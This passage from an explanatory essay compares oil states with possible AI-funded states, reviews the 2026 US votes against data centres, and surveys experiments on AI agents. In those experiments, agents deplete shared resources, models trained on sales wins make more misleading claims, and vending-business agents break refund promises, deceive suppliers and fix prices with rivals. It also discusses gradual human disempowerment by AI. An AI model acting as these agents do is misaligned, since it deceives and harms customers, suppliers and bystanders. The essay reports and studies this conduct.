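Three oil producers show how differently governments can use such income. These approximate figures are for 2019:

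| | Equatorial Guinea | Qatar | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $8,000 | $62,000 | $76,000 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 62 years | 80 years | 83 years |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| PM2.5, micrograms per cubic metre | Few measurements | 60–75 | 7 |

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, became a major oil producer in the mid-1990s. Its GDP per person rose to well over $15,000 before output declined, but in 2019 its children were still about 40 times as likely as Norwegian children to die before age five. Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979, and his government has largely refused to register independent trade unions. Without independent unions or competitive elections, people have few ways to turn the country's income into better health care or safer work. The lack of air monitoring also makes it harder for them to prove that their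 air is polluted.

Obiang had already been in power for more than 15 years when the oil boom began, so oil didn't create his government. Norway's institutions are also older than its oil. All Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than half a century before the country found its first large oil field in 1969. Its governments put much of the oil revenue into a public fund and kept taxing wages and purchases. In 1991, Norway introduced a carbon tax that also covered offshore oil and gas production. Fewer than two in every 100,000 Norwegian workers now die in workplace accidents each year.

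Norway is also less dependent on oil. In Ross's figures for the mid-1990s, fuel exports were 13 per cent of GDP in Norway and 34 per cent in Qatar. So the Norwegian government still has to bargain with taxpayers, and its success doesn't show what a democracy would do if it no longer needed their money.

Qatar allows a comparison between citizens and migrants within one country. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population. They pay no income tax and get free health care, and many have well-paid government jobs. They can't vote out the emir, but he has reasons to keep them content. Migrants, many of them from South Asia, make up about 95 per cent of the workforce. The economy depends heavily on their labour, but most can't become citizens, and the law bars them from joining trade unions.

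Until 2020, migrants in Qatar also needed their employer's permission to change jobs. In the example of the dangerous mill, safety improved because workers could leave for a safer one, and this rule took that option away. In 2021, Qatar introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, plus food and lodging. The wage alone comes to about $3,300 a year, roughly a twentieth of Qatar's GDP per person. The reforms followed years of foreign criticism before the 2022 football World Cup, so some of the pressure came from people who, like the migrants, had no vote in Qatar.

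National averages are a poor measure of these workers' health. Gulf states screen migrants for disease before they arrive, and most go home before they grow old. The International Labour Organization counted 50 deaths from work accidents in Qatar in 2020, which put the death rate not far above Norway's. But officials have often recorded the deaths of young migrants as natural without finding out whether heat or exhaustion contributed.

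Qatar is much richer than China, but its air is much dirtier, partly because of desert dust that no government could remove. Air quality is therefore a poor measure of how well Qatar's government responds to its people. Working conditions are a better measure. Citizens and migrants share the same dirty outdoor air, but a builder breathes far more of it than an official in an air-conditioned office. Migrants do most of the work, while citizens receive much more of the income and have more influence over the government. This suggests that workers who are needed may still be treated badly if they can't bargain, and that a ruler may provide for citizens whose labour he hardly needs.

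### Governments that live on AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply the argument about oil to AI. They predict that once AI systems can do all work, states and companies will no longer have an incentive to care about ordinary people. Governments and employers now get a return from education and health care because people work. If AI systems produced the revenue instead, that return would disappear, as it does in the invented city when its government lives on oil.

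Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states funded by taxes on AI profits. Such a state would need skilled citizens less and have less to lose by reducing their political power. They also see a danger in the usual remedy of taxing AI firms and sharing the money. OpenAI's proposed dividends, for example, could replace lost wages and restore the first of the four links. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, which could weaken the political influence they would need to get clean air or safe housing.

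An AI tax would differ from oil revenue because someone in the country would still be paying it. If a few AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue, it would have to bargain with them. They could ask for cheap electricity and light regulation, while people living near their power stations would have only their votes to bargain with. If the state owned the AI systems instead, it would be more like the oil states after nationalization.

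Norway had democratic institutions long before it had oil, which is a reason to doubt that AI revenue would have the same effect everywhere. Most of the evidence on oil concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, while many of the countries likely to receive large AI revenues are democracies. Their citizens could pass laws about the money before they lose their jobs, while they still have leverage as workers and taxpayers. But Norwegians have kept working and paying taxes, so their experience can't show how long such laws would last after citizens lose that leverage.

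Rulers also have reasons to please people who pay no tax. Ross's review cites Kevin Morrison's finding that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spend more on social programmes. A ruler who fears revolt may provide cheap fuel and hospitals, even if healthier workers would bring him no more revenue. He may care less about pollution that makes people ill slowly, because they are less likely to blame him for it. He can suppress a revolt only if police and soldiers obey him, so he has a reason not to harm their families.

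Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit as well. Surveillance systems could identify organizers before a protest began, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an order to fire. No oil state has had a security force that needed so few people, so rulers with such systems may be less responsive to their citizens than the rulers of oil states have been.

AI revenue may also be harder to live on than oil revenue. An oil field stays valuable for decades with little more than maintenance, but an AI system can lose its value when a competitor builds a better one. A government that relied on AI might therefore have to keep attracting researchers and investors, which would give at least those people some influence. It might also spend so much of its revenue on chips and power stations that it had less left for public services than an oil state has.

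Oil states still depend on people elsewhere. Qatar can pay its citizens because foreign households and firms buy its gas, mostly with money that people earned by working. It spends much of that income on food, cars and medicines that workers abroad produce. Foreign buyers and governments can also press for changes, as they did over Qatar's labour laws. If AI systems replaced workers in most countries at once, governments could no longer count on this demand from abroad, unless people received an income in some other way.

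## American voters and AI data centres in 2026

Most Americans still pay taxes and can vote out their leaders, unlike the citizens of most oil states. In 2026, many of them voted against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. The ones that companies now build for AI need far more land, electricity and water than older ones. In a post quoted in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a Reddit user complained that one planned campus would use nearly five times as much power as all the local homes, businesses and public buildings combined. Neighbours also object to the noise and generator exhaust.

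### From Port Washington to the November elections

The first ballot measure to restrict data centres passed on 7 April in Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, residents voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require voters' approval for large tax increment districts, which use the extra property tax from a new development to cover some of its costs. Officials had already approved the data centre campus that provoked the measure, so the vote did not affect it. Bisnow reports that an attempt to recall the mayor had also failed.

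That spring, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million plan to turn a closed mill into a data centre, according to *Why Better‑off Cities and Towns See More Benefits From Data Centers* (Yue and Zeng, 2026). She signed a law barring state tax incentives for the industry. MultiState notes that opponents elsewhere turned to local ballots after the veto.

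On 2 June, voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, passed a permanent ban on data centres by 86 to 14 per cent. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that at least one of the projects the ban covered was nearly ready for construction. Denver chose a moratorium instead, which gives a city time to write rules.

The largest set of votes was held in the elections of 3 November. Early reports gave different totals, but National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* gives a complete count of 41 measures in ten states. Voters favoured new limits in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count for the year up to 4 November, in which 46 of 47 votes went against the industry. The two counts are consistent if all six earlier votes also went against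 it.

Across the November ballot measures on data centres, 77 per cent of voters voted for restrictions, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). One opposition group estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

The votes on data centres in ten states were local, and many of the measures only set limits. Several applied only to facilities that use more than 25 megawatts, and others imposed a 180-day pause. Some headlines overstated the results, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) claimed that all ten states had voted to ban data centres. Ohio went further than most, with twelve city charter amendments against the largest facilities, as WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports. Campaigners for a statewide ban there have postponed their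 attempt to 2027.

The industry then won a vote in Arkansas. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville allowed the local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). KUAR (2026) reported that about a hundred people, but only two of the six council members, had attended a tense town hall about the project in July.

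### Exhaust, noise, water and electricity bills

Voters objected to data centres over rising electricity bills and over harms that have no price, such as noise, exhaust and a shrinking water supply. Polls from 2026 differ on which kind of harm matters more to voters. The figures below come from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Gallup poll reported by Semafor, and Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026).

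| Concern | Talking Points Memo, August | Gallup, March | Verasight, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or use of resources | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| Quality of life | 15% | 22% | No figure |
| Household costs | 10% | 20% | 59% |
| Distrust of AI | 13% | No figure | No figure |

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement between the surveys. In the August survey, people explained their views in their own words, and few mentioned bills. Verasight asked people to choose from a list that included higher energy and water prices, and most people selected those price increases. Gallup's percentages cover only opponents of data centres, and its first category includes energy use, which could refer to either pollution or higher prices.

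People respond strongly to a stated cost. In a poll reported by E&E News, 48 per cent of those who had been open to a local data centre turned against it when the question included a $25 increase in costs. But a Harvard survey from November 2025, described by the university's Salata Institute, found that expected effects on quality of life mattered more than electricity prices.

The measures also mix the two kinds of harm. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The 25-megawatt limits reflect worries about household electricity rates and grid reliability. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval* describes a proposal for the state's 2028 ballot that would make developers protect other customers from higher bills, prove that there is enough water, and win the approval of two thirds of local voters.

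An unpriced harm can also become a priced one. Once a new user strains a shared water supply, everyone may have to pay more for water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a projected rise of 33 per cent in water and sewer rates over two years in Newton County, Georgia, where developers have been building data centres. Wholesale electricity costs have more than doubled in some areas with data centres, according to an analysis cited by Fortune (2026), but the effect on electricity prices has probably been small in most of the country.

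Some voters may have been judging AI rather than the data centres themselves. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomized experiment. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge a data centre by what they think of the AI industry.

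The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and early summer, while opinions of AI hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were almost as opposed as people who never used it. Dislike of AI may explain some of the opposition, but it doesn't explain the increase.

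The National Security Institute also asked opponents how much money would change their minds, and the median answer in its *Data Center Opinion Project* was $10,000. This is the least they would accept to put up with a harm, so unlike willingness to pay, it isn't limited by their incomes. Paying that amount to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, less than 4 per cent of the cost of the Clarksville project. But the question was hypothetical, and some people said no amount would be enough.

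### Whether richer places resisted more

If higher incomes increase opposition to data centres, richer places should resist them more than poorer places that face similar projects. Opposition to a nearby harm isn't enough to show that wealth caused the opposition, since poor people dislike noise and smoke too. Rising incomes also can't explain a 12-point increase in opposition within a few months.

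The most direct comparison, *Data Center Blocking Ain’t Class Warfare*, matched 1,479 operating, proposed or cancelled data centres to census data on the surrounding neighbourhoods. Nearly one in five projects in neighbourhoods with below-median incomes met resistance, compared with fewer than one in 25 in the richest quarter. Collins (2026), in *The working class are rallying to oppose datacenters*, described this as working-class areas resisting at five times the rate of wealthy ones.

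That conclusion is too strong for an analysis that its author calls non-rigorous. Operating data centres are in neighbourhoods with a median income of about $105,000, compared with about $89,000 for proposed ones. The newer projects are often much larger, so poorer areas may resist more because they face worse projects. Developers may also avoid rich suburbs where they expect opposition, so that resistance would never appear in the data.

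People interviewed for *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of Georgia, thought that wealthier neighbourhoods organized faster and blocked more projects. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that only a quarter of nearly 700 local restrictions were in rural areas, although developers plan to build two thirds of new facilities there. This is consistent with the interviewees' view, since rural areas are usually poorer. But rural areas also have fewer local newspapers and less experience with data centres, so income may not be the reason.

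Loudoun County in Virginia, one of the richest counties in the country, accepted many data centres. The Next Web's *Most Americans don't want an AI data centre next door* reports that taxes from the data centres have helped nearly double school spending while homeowners' tax rates fell. Rich residents may value quiet more than poorer residents do, but they can also accept some noise in exchange for better schools.

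The ballot results are little help in judging whether income affected the vote, because nearly every place voted the same way. A better test would compare support for the same measure in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, as economists did with California's environmental initiatives, and adjust for who expected jobs or lower taxes. No good study of this kind seems to exist yet, so the 2026 votes are evidence that the political route works, but not that higher incomes strengthened it.

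### Cancelled projects, moved projects and private power stations

Local opposition seems to stop some projects. In the neighbourhood analysis, developers cancelled or suspended about 27 per cent of the projects that people resisted. Of all cancelled or suspended projects, 58.5 per cent had met documented resistance, compared with 16.5 per cent of those still going ahead. Some of the opposed projects would have failed anyway for lack of money or power. Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 20 proposals worth $98 billion that opponents or state governments had blocked or delayed in a single quarter, but the delayed projects may still go ahead.

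More restrictions followed within days of the November vote. Boise adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" even though nobody had applied to build one, and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own until June 2027. These rules may not affect projects that already have permission, because many states protect existing approvals. They may benefit the owners of finished data centres, who will face fewer new competitors and can charge higher rents.

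Developers can also move. If a company gives up a city site and builds in a county without restrictions, the noise and exhaust move with it, as pollution did when dirty factories relocated. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WVXU he hoped Ohio wouldn't go so far that it drove developers to other states.

A developer who generates his own electricity can avoid raising his neighbours' bills but may pollute their air. Suppose a data centre on the public grid would add $200 a year to the bills of each of a town's 10,000 households, or $2 million a year in total. The town insists that the data centre supply its own power, so the developer installs gas turbines. Bills stay the same, but each household would pay $250 a year to be rid of the exhaust, so the total harm is now $2.5 million a year and no longer appears on bills.

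In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built a supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days and used gas turbines to supply power the grid couldn't yet provide. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. It estimated they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That July, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

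The estimate is of what the turbines could emit, not what people breathed. Air tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered. But the tests were brief and didn't measure ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react with other gases in sunlight, so they don't show how much harm the turbines did.

xAI also installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and in March 2026 that state's regulators approved 41 permanent ones. The exhaust can drift into Memphis, whose residents have no vote in Mississippi. Historically Black neighbourhoods in Memphis and mostly white ones in Southaven have opposed the project together, according to the magazine Convergence. In October, the Memphis council rejected an 18-month moratorium on a tied vote and then passed a 135-day pause by seven votes to five. Neither could have applied to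 Southaven.

### The president and the value of cleaner air

President Trump strongly supported building data centres. Talking Points Memo reports that he associated places without them with crime and "squalor", and that after the elections he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centres overseas. If he carried out the threat, developers would have more reason to look for sites in American towns that had not restricted construction.

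Towns can refuse a data centre, but federal and state agencies set most of the limits on what its turbines emit. In January 2026, the EPA issued new limits for gas turbines. In its economic analysis, the agency estimated how many tons of pollution the limits would prevent, but no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had implied more certainty than the science allowed, and said it would still consider people's health.

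This can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis even if the expected number of deaths stays the same. Suppose a stricter limit would cost turbine owners $50 million a year and prevent ten deaths. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $100 million, twice the cost. Without that value, the analysis includes the $50 million cost but no monetary benefit. The estimate of ten deaths may well be uncertain, but leaving it out has the same effect as counting the benefit as zero.

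In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, health becomes an omitted attribute if officials follow only the money totals, which they don't have to do. The law forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets national limits on common pollutants in outdoor air, so the change matters most for rules about particular equipment, where the agency has to weigh costs.

### The case for building

Supporters argue that data centres help the places around them. Yue and Zeng tracked counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. In the longer term, employment rose by about 3.5 per cent and wages by about 5 per cent. A data centre may employ only 30 to 60 full-time workers, so most of the gain came from other businesses.

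These benefits were mostly in metropolitan counties, which already had contractors and suppliers. The effect on jobs and wages was negligible in less populous counties, where developers plan most of the new facilities. A rural town may still gain tax revenue, unless it waives the taxes to attract the project. In discussions reported by the think tank Third Way, participants thought the construction would benefit somebody else.

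Building unions support many data centre projects because a large one can keep electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers in well-paid jobs for years. These jobs end when construction does, but building workers are used to moving between projects, and a regional ban would leave them fewer projects to move to. Like the workers in California's logging and farming counties, they lose more from a restriction than most voters do.

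Tietz also notes that not every data centre serves AI. WVXU reports that cloud computing still accounts for most of data centres' online work, although AI is the main reason companies are building new ones. After the elections, another industry group published a pledge that its members would pay for their own power and use less water. Its spokesman argued that towns should regulate these problems rather than ban the buildings. The village of Perry, Ohio, took that approach with a measure that holds developers to their promises on jobs and tax revenue and restricts noise if they receive tax breaks. The industry group's pledge is voluntary, so it would protect residents less than a rule like Perry's.

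People still made all these decisions. Company executives chose the sites, voters in Harwood and Clarksville sided with developers, and residents elsewhere were able to refuse because state law let them put the question on a ballot. That right already has limits. In Independence, Missouri, opponents petitioned for a vote on a data centre's tax incentives, but in March a judge ruled that the city didn't have to hold one.

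## AI agents given shared resources and sales targets in experiments

People made all the decisions about those data centres, and some of those people would have had to live beside them. Since 2024, researchers have run small experiments in which AI systems, rather than people, manage fisheries, factories and shops. Most of the experiments use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as agents that choose actions rather than only answer questions.

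If agents look after goods that their instructions leave out, human demand matters less. But an agent might protect a river because its instructions mention the river, because its own income depends on the water, or because its training gave it some regard for the people downstream. Only that regard could replace demand from residents who no longer have the income or votes to insist on clean water.

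### Fish, grass and river water

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery task, they play fishermen on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses and nobody can fish again. A run counts as a survival if the fish last all 12 months.

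The five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month without shrinking the stock. At $1,000 a ton, each would earn $120,000 over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each has earned $20,000. The pasture task uses the same arithmetic, but with sheep eating grass. In the pollution task, the agents own factories, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1 per cent of the water in a shared river.

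Most of the models used up the resource almost at once. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, preserved the resource in 53 per cent of runs across the three tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent. In the pollution task, GPT-4o preserved the river in two of five runs and Claude 3 Opus in none.

These results provide little evidence about whether the agents cared about other people. Each agent had instructions to maximize its long-run income, and an agent that ruined the river lost its own future earnings. Nobody in the simulation drinks from the river or swims in it, so the water is closer to a raw material than to an amenity.

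Many of the failures look like planning mistakes. Models that did better on separate tests of calculating a sustainable harvest also survived longer. Agents survived four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues reminded them that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With the reminder, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 each preserved the river in all five runs. GPT-4 had failed in all five without it.

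The researchers also added one agent to an established group of four and told the newcomer to make money without caring whether the resource ran out. The fishery still survived every run, but the pasture and the river collapsed every time.

### Reasoning models and unequal power

Later experiments tested whether more capable models cooperate better. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens apiece and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent that gives one token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, while the group gets 1.6. A household that pays for cleaner city air faces the same problem, because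 most of the benefit goes to others.

The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal, so the results reflect the models' default behavior. Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o gave 13.7. Among the reasoning models, o1-preview gave 9.2 and o1-mini 5.4, leaving the cost to the agents that contributed more. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, gave 12.6 tokens when it reasoned longer and 9.3 when it reasoned less, so longer reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

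Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested newer models and gave one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to that limit. An agent's payoff in a round is

z/3 + R/4

where z is the number of dollars it takes and R is what all four leave behind. An agent that takes another $3 gains one point and loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, so it comes out 0.25 ahead. Each of the other three loses 0.75.

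In one version, all four have equal power. In another, a "boss" sees what the others have taken before it chooses, but can take no more than $30, the same limit as everyone else. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. Borah ran each version five times per model, with these results:

| Model | Pool lasted 12 rounds: equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
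| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

When agents had equal power, the reasoning model o3 did as well as the ordinary models, while o4-mini, also a reasoning model, did worse. Unequal power made a much larger difference. GPT-5 preserved the pool as a boss, but as a king it exhausted the pool after about four rounds on average. Only the boss had the $30 limit, which works like a legal cap on emissions, so GPT-5's good record in that role depended on a rule it couldn't break. GPT-4o preserved the pool even without the limit, so an older model can show more restraint than a newer one.

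In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could write and vote on rules for a shared fishery. This raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when the lake could not support all five. The rules protected the voters' own livelihoods, and nobody outside the group could vote.

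### Pollution that harms somebody else

In a simpler simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), pollution harms a party called the principal rather than the agent that causes it. The agent can take a fast, dirty route to its goal, a slower and cleaner one, or a detour that removes pollution, and it is rewarded only for arriving quickly. It overwhelmingly chose the fast route, and pollution built up, as the omitted-attribute result predicts.

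Pollution fell once the agent received a subsidy that covered its cleanup costs. The agent's goal had not changed, so the improvement depended on the subsidy. In a real economy, the money would have to come from people who wanted less pollution and could afford to pay for it, or from a government acting for them.

### Training for sales, votes and likes

None of the language models described so far was trained further on its payoffs in these games. Companies do train models on results, however, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how this affects the models' honesty. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article.

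Another model then played 20 customers, voters or readers, who chose between two messages. El and Zou trained the writers on the messages that won. In one method, they also trained them to predict the audience's comments. The model was therefore told to be truthful but rewarded for being chosen, and a misled customer or voter would bear the harm. With the second method, the results were:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
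|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The problem became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. But some of the increases are tiny. Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 in a test of 1,024 products, which El and Zou report as a 14 per cent increase. In their abstract, they pair that increase with a 6.3-point gain in sales that came from the other training method.

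A repeat of the experiment used an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, but invented figures in campaign speeches became neither more nor less common on average. The evidence is therefore stronger that competition increases misleading pitches and populism than that it makes models less truthful in general.

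El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans. The test didn't measure whether the pitches misled people. Real customers can return a product or complain to a regulator, which the simulated ones couldn't.

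Customers' choices influenced the seller in this experiment, as the market route requires. But customers can reward honesty only when they can recognize it. Workers similarly had trouble recognizing the danger of dust that harmed their lungs years later.

### Agents that run a business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer test by the testing company Andon Labs, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, and its score, averaged over five runs, also rewards making money.

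Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended a year of running a vending machine with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar but never paid it. In a version with competing machines, it agreed with a rival to charge $3 for bottled water, and it raised its Kit Kat prices by 75 per cent when another machine ran out.

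Conduct did not improve steadily in later models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 gave up most of this misconduct, fixed prices less often and performed worse. Honesty may not explain the worse performance, because the model also did worse on an unrelated test. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer, although it joined price cartels. The next Claude model went back to deceiving suppliers, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

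Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between three newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

The losses in these reports were money lost by simulated customers, suppliers and rivals. A model's failure to pay a refund may show how it treats people who can't force it to pay, but not whether it would spend money on quieter machines or shorter hours for delivery drivers.

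*CEO Arena* (2026) reports "externalities", the economists' term for effects on people outside a decision. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned its firm about $116,000 more than a simple rule-based manager did in the same position. The other seven firms appear to have gained about $50,000 each. But these externalities are changes in competitors' results, so they exclude effects on other people, such as those who live near a factory.

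Agents also traded real goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of the company's San Francisco employees for a week. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, or about $22 each. Anthropic wanted to know whether agents could work out what the buyers and sellers wanted and make deals that pleased them. That question leaves out effects on other people, and a small sale between colleagues rarely harms anyone else.

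### From simulations to real firms

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations often have only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact. A real company deals with many more parties, including employees who can object, lenders who check its accounts and courts that can fine it. Some of the misconduct in the simulations might therefore be less profitable in practice.

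Other differences could make real harm worse. GovSim's agents know exactly how much clean water is left, and the damage appears within a month, whereas a company's pollution may take decades to make people ill, and the agent might never receive a report of it. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models must choose between an operational goal, such as a higher crop yield, and an option that spares people from harm. The harm is part of the question, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would look for harm nobody had mentioned.

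The instructions can also determine the result. In *Law in Silico* (2025), the prompt for a simulated company gives it the sole mission of maximizing capital and ensuring long-term profitability. The company's profit depends on its workers' hours, wages and safety spending. If the agent cut safety spending, it would be following its instructions, so the cut would reveal little about what the model would do without them. It would still be a realistic warning, because a real owner could give the same instructions.

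Adding the amenity to the instructions would probably help. GovSim's reminder helped agents that had misjudged the consequences of their own harvests, but only to protect their future income. El and Zou's instruction to be truthful didn't stop misleading pitches from increasing when training rewarded persuasion, though most pitches contained no misleading claims. Enforced limits may be more reliable. GPT-5 preserved the pool when it couldn't take more than $30. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* cites work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which collusion between agents fell only under strict enforcement.

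Whoever instructs an AI agent also has to specify how much the amenity is worth. Suppose the owner of the mills in the invented city tells an AI manager to maximize profit and keep the air reasonably clean. The manager can't tell whether to spend $25 million a year on filters, because "reasonably" might mean spending $5 million or $50 million. If the residents would pay $30 million, the filters are worth buying, but the manager needs a reason to find out what they would pay and to count their benefit as well as the owner's cost.

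## An economy in which AI systems decide what is produced

An AI system managing a mill has a reason to find out what residents would pay for cleaner air only if ignoring them hurts the mill's owner. For now it can, because residents may refuse to work for him, move away or elect a council that limits smoke. People who expect AI to weaken this pressure often treat three different changes as one. Residents could receive a smaller share of the economy's income, they could keep their income but leave the decisions to AI systems, or AI systems could become the main buyers.

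### Three ways to lose influence

The first of the four links breaks if residents receive a smaller share of income. If AI systems did nearly all the work in the invented city, the new income could go to owners abroad, as it did in the earlier case of foreign shareholders.

Delegation breaks the third link, between what people value and what producers learn. A well-off household might tell a shopping agent to find the cheapest cloth and never mention that it would pay 5 per cent more for cloth from a mill with filters. Another agent might invest the household's savings for the highest return, perhaps in the mill whose smoke the family breathes. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that agents able to carry out long tasks with little human oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. They add that prices may no longer reflect what people know and want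 if these agents favour certain marketplaces or if somebody else manipulates their choices.

If firms run by AI became the mills' main customers, the fourth link would fail. A boycott by residents would barely reduce the mills' sales. A landlord beside a mill loses rent when tenants dislike the smoke, but he would no longer have that reason to complain if he let the land to a data centre. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies economies of AI agents partly by how separate they are from the human economy. Separating the markets might contain a financial crash, but pollution would still spread from one economy to the other.

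These problems need different remedies. Sharing out the income would help residents who had become poor, but the household whose agent ignores the smoke would still need to give the agent better instructions. Those instructions wouldn't help people whom no producer needs as customers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that all three changes could follow from ordinary competition, even if no AI system tries to seize power. People influence the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose an employer whose values they share. They also influence it without trying, because firms need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

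They expect firms to hand over decisions because AI systems will decide faster, work without rest and cost little to copy. Employing people also means complying with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while few such rules apply to AI, so the rules that protect workers could become a reason to replace them. Once firms and workers expect a job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills it needs, and the job is automated sooner. Companies that insist on close human oversight may also lose out to competitors that don't.

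In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on shares, public payments or a basic income, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. GDP may grow quickly while most economic activity serves the AI systems' own operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Goods that need little besides computing, such as entertainment, might still be cheap.

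Wages may rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, as they do in a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include. This makes their argument hard to test, because a decade of rising wages would fit both their view and the view that workers have nothing to fear.

The history of cleaner air and safer work only partly supports this argument. Firms' need for workers put pressure on them, but American factories cut their emissions mainly because of regulation, and much of the improvement in safety followed compensation laws and union demands. If AI weakens people's position as workers, cleaner air and safer work will depend heavily on whether people can still get such laws passed and enforced.

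### The production web

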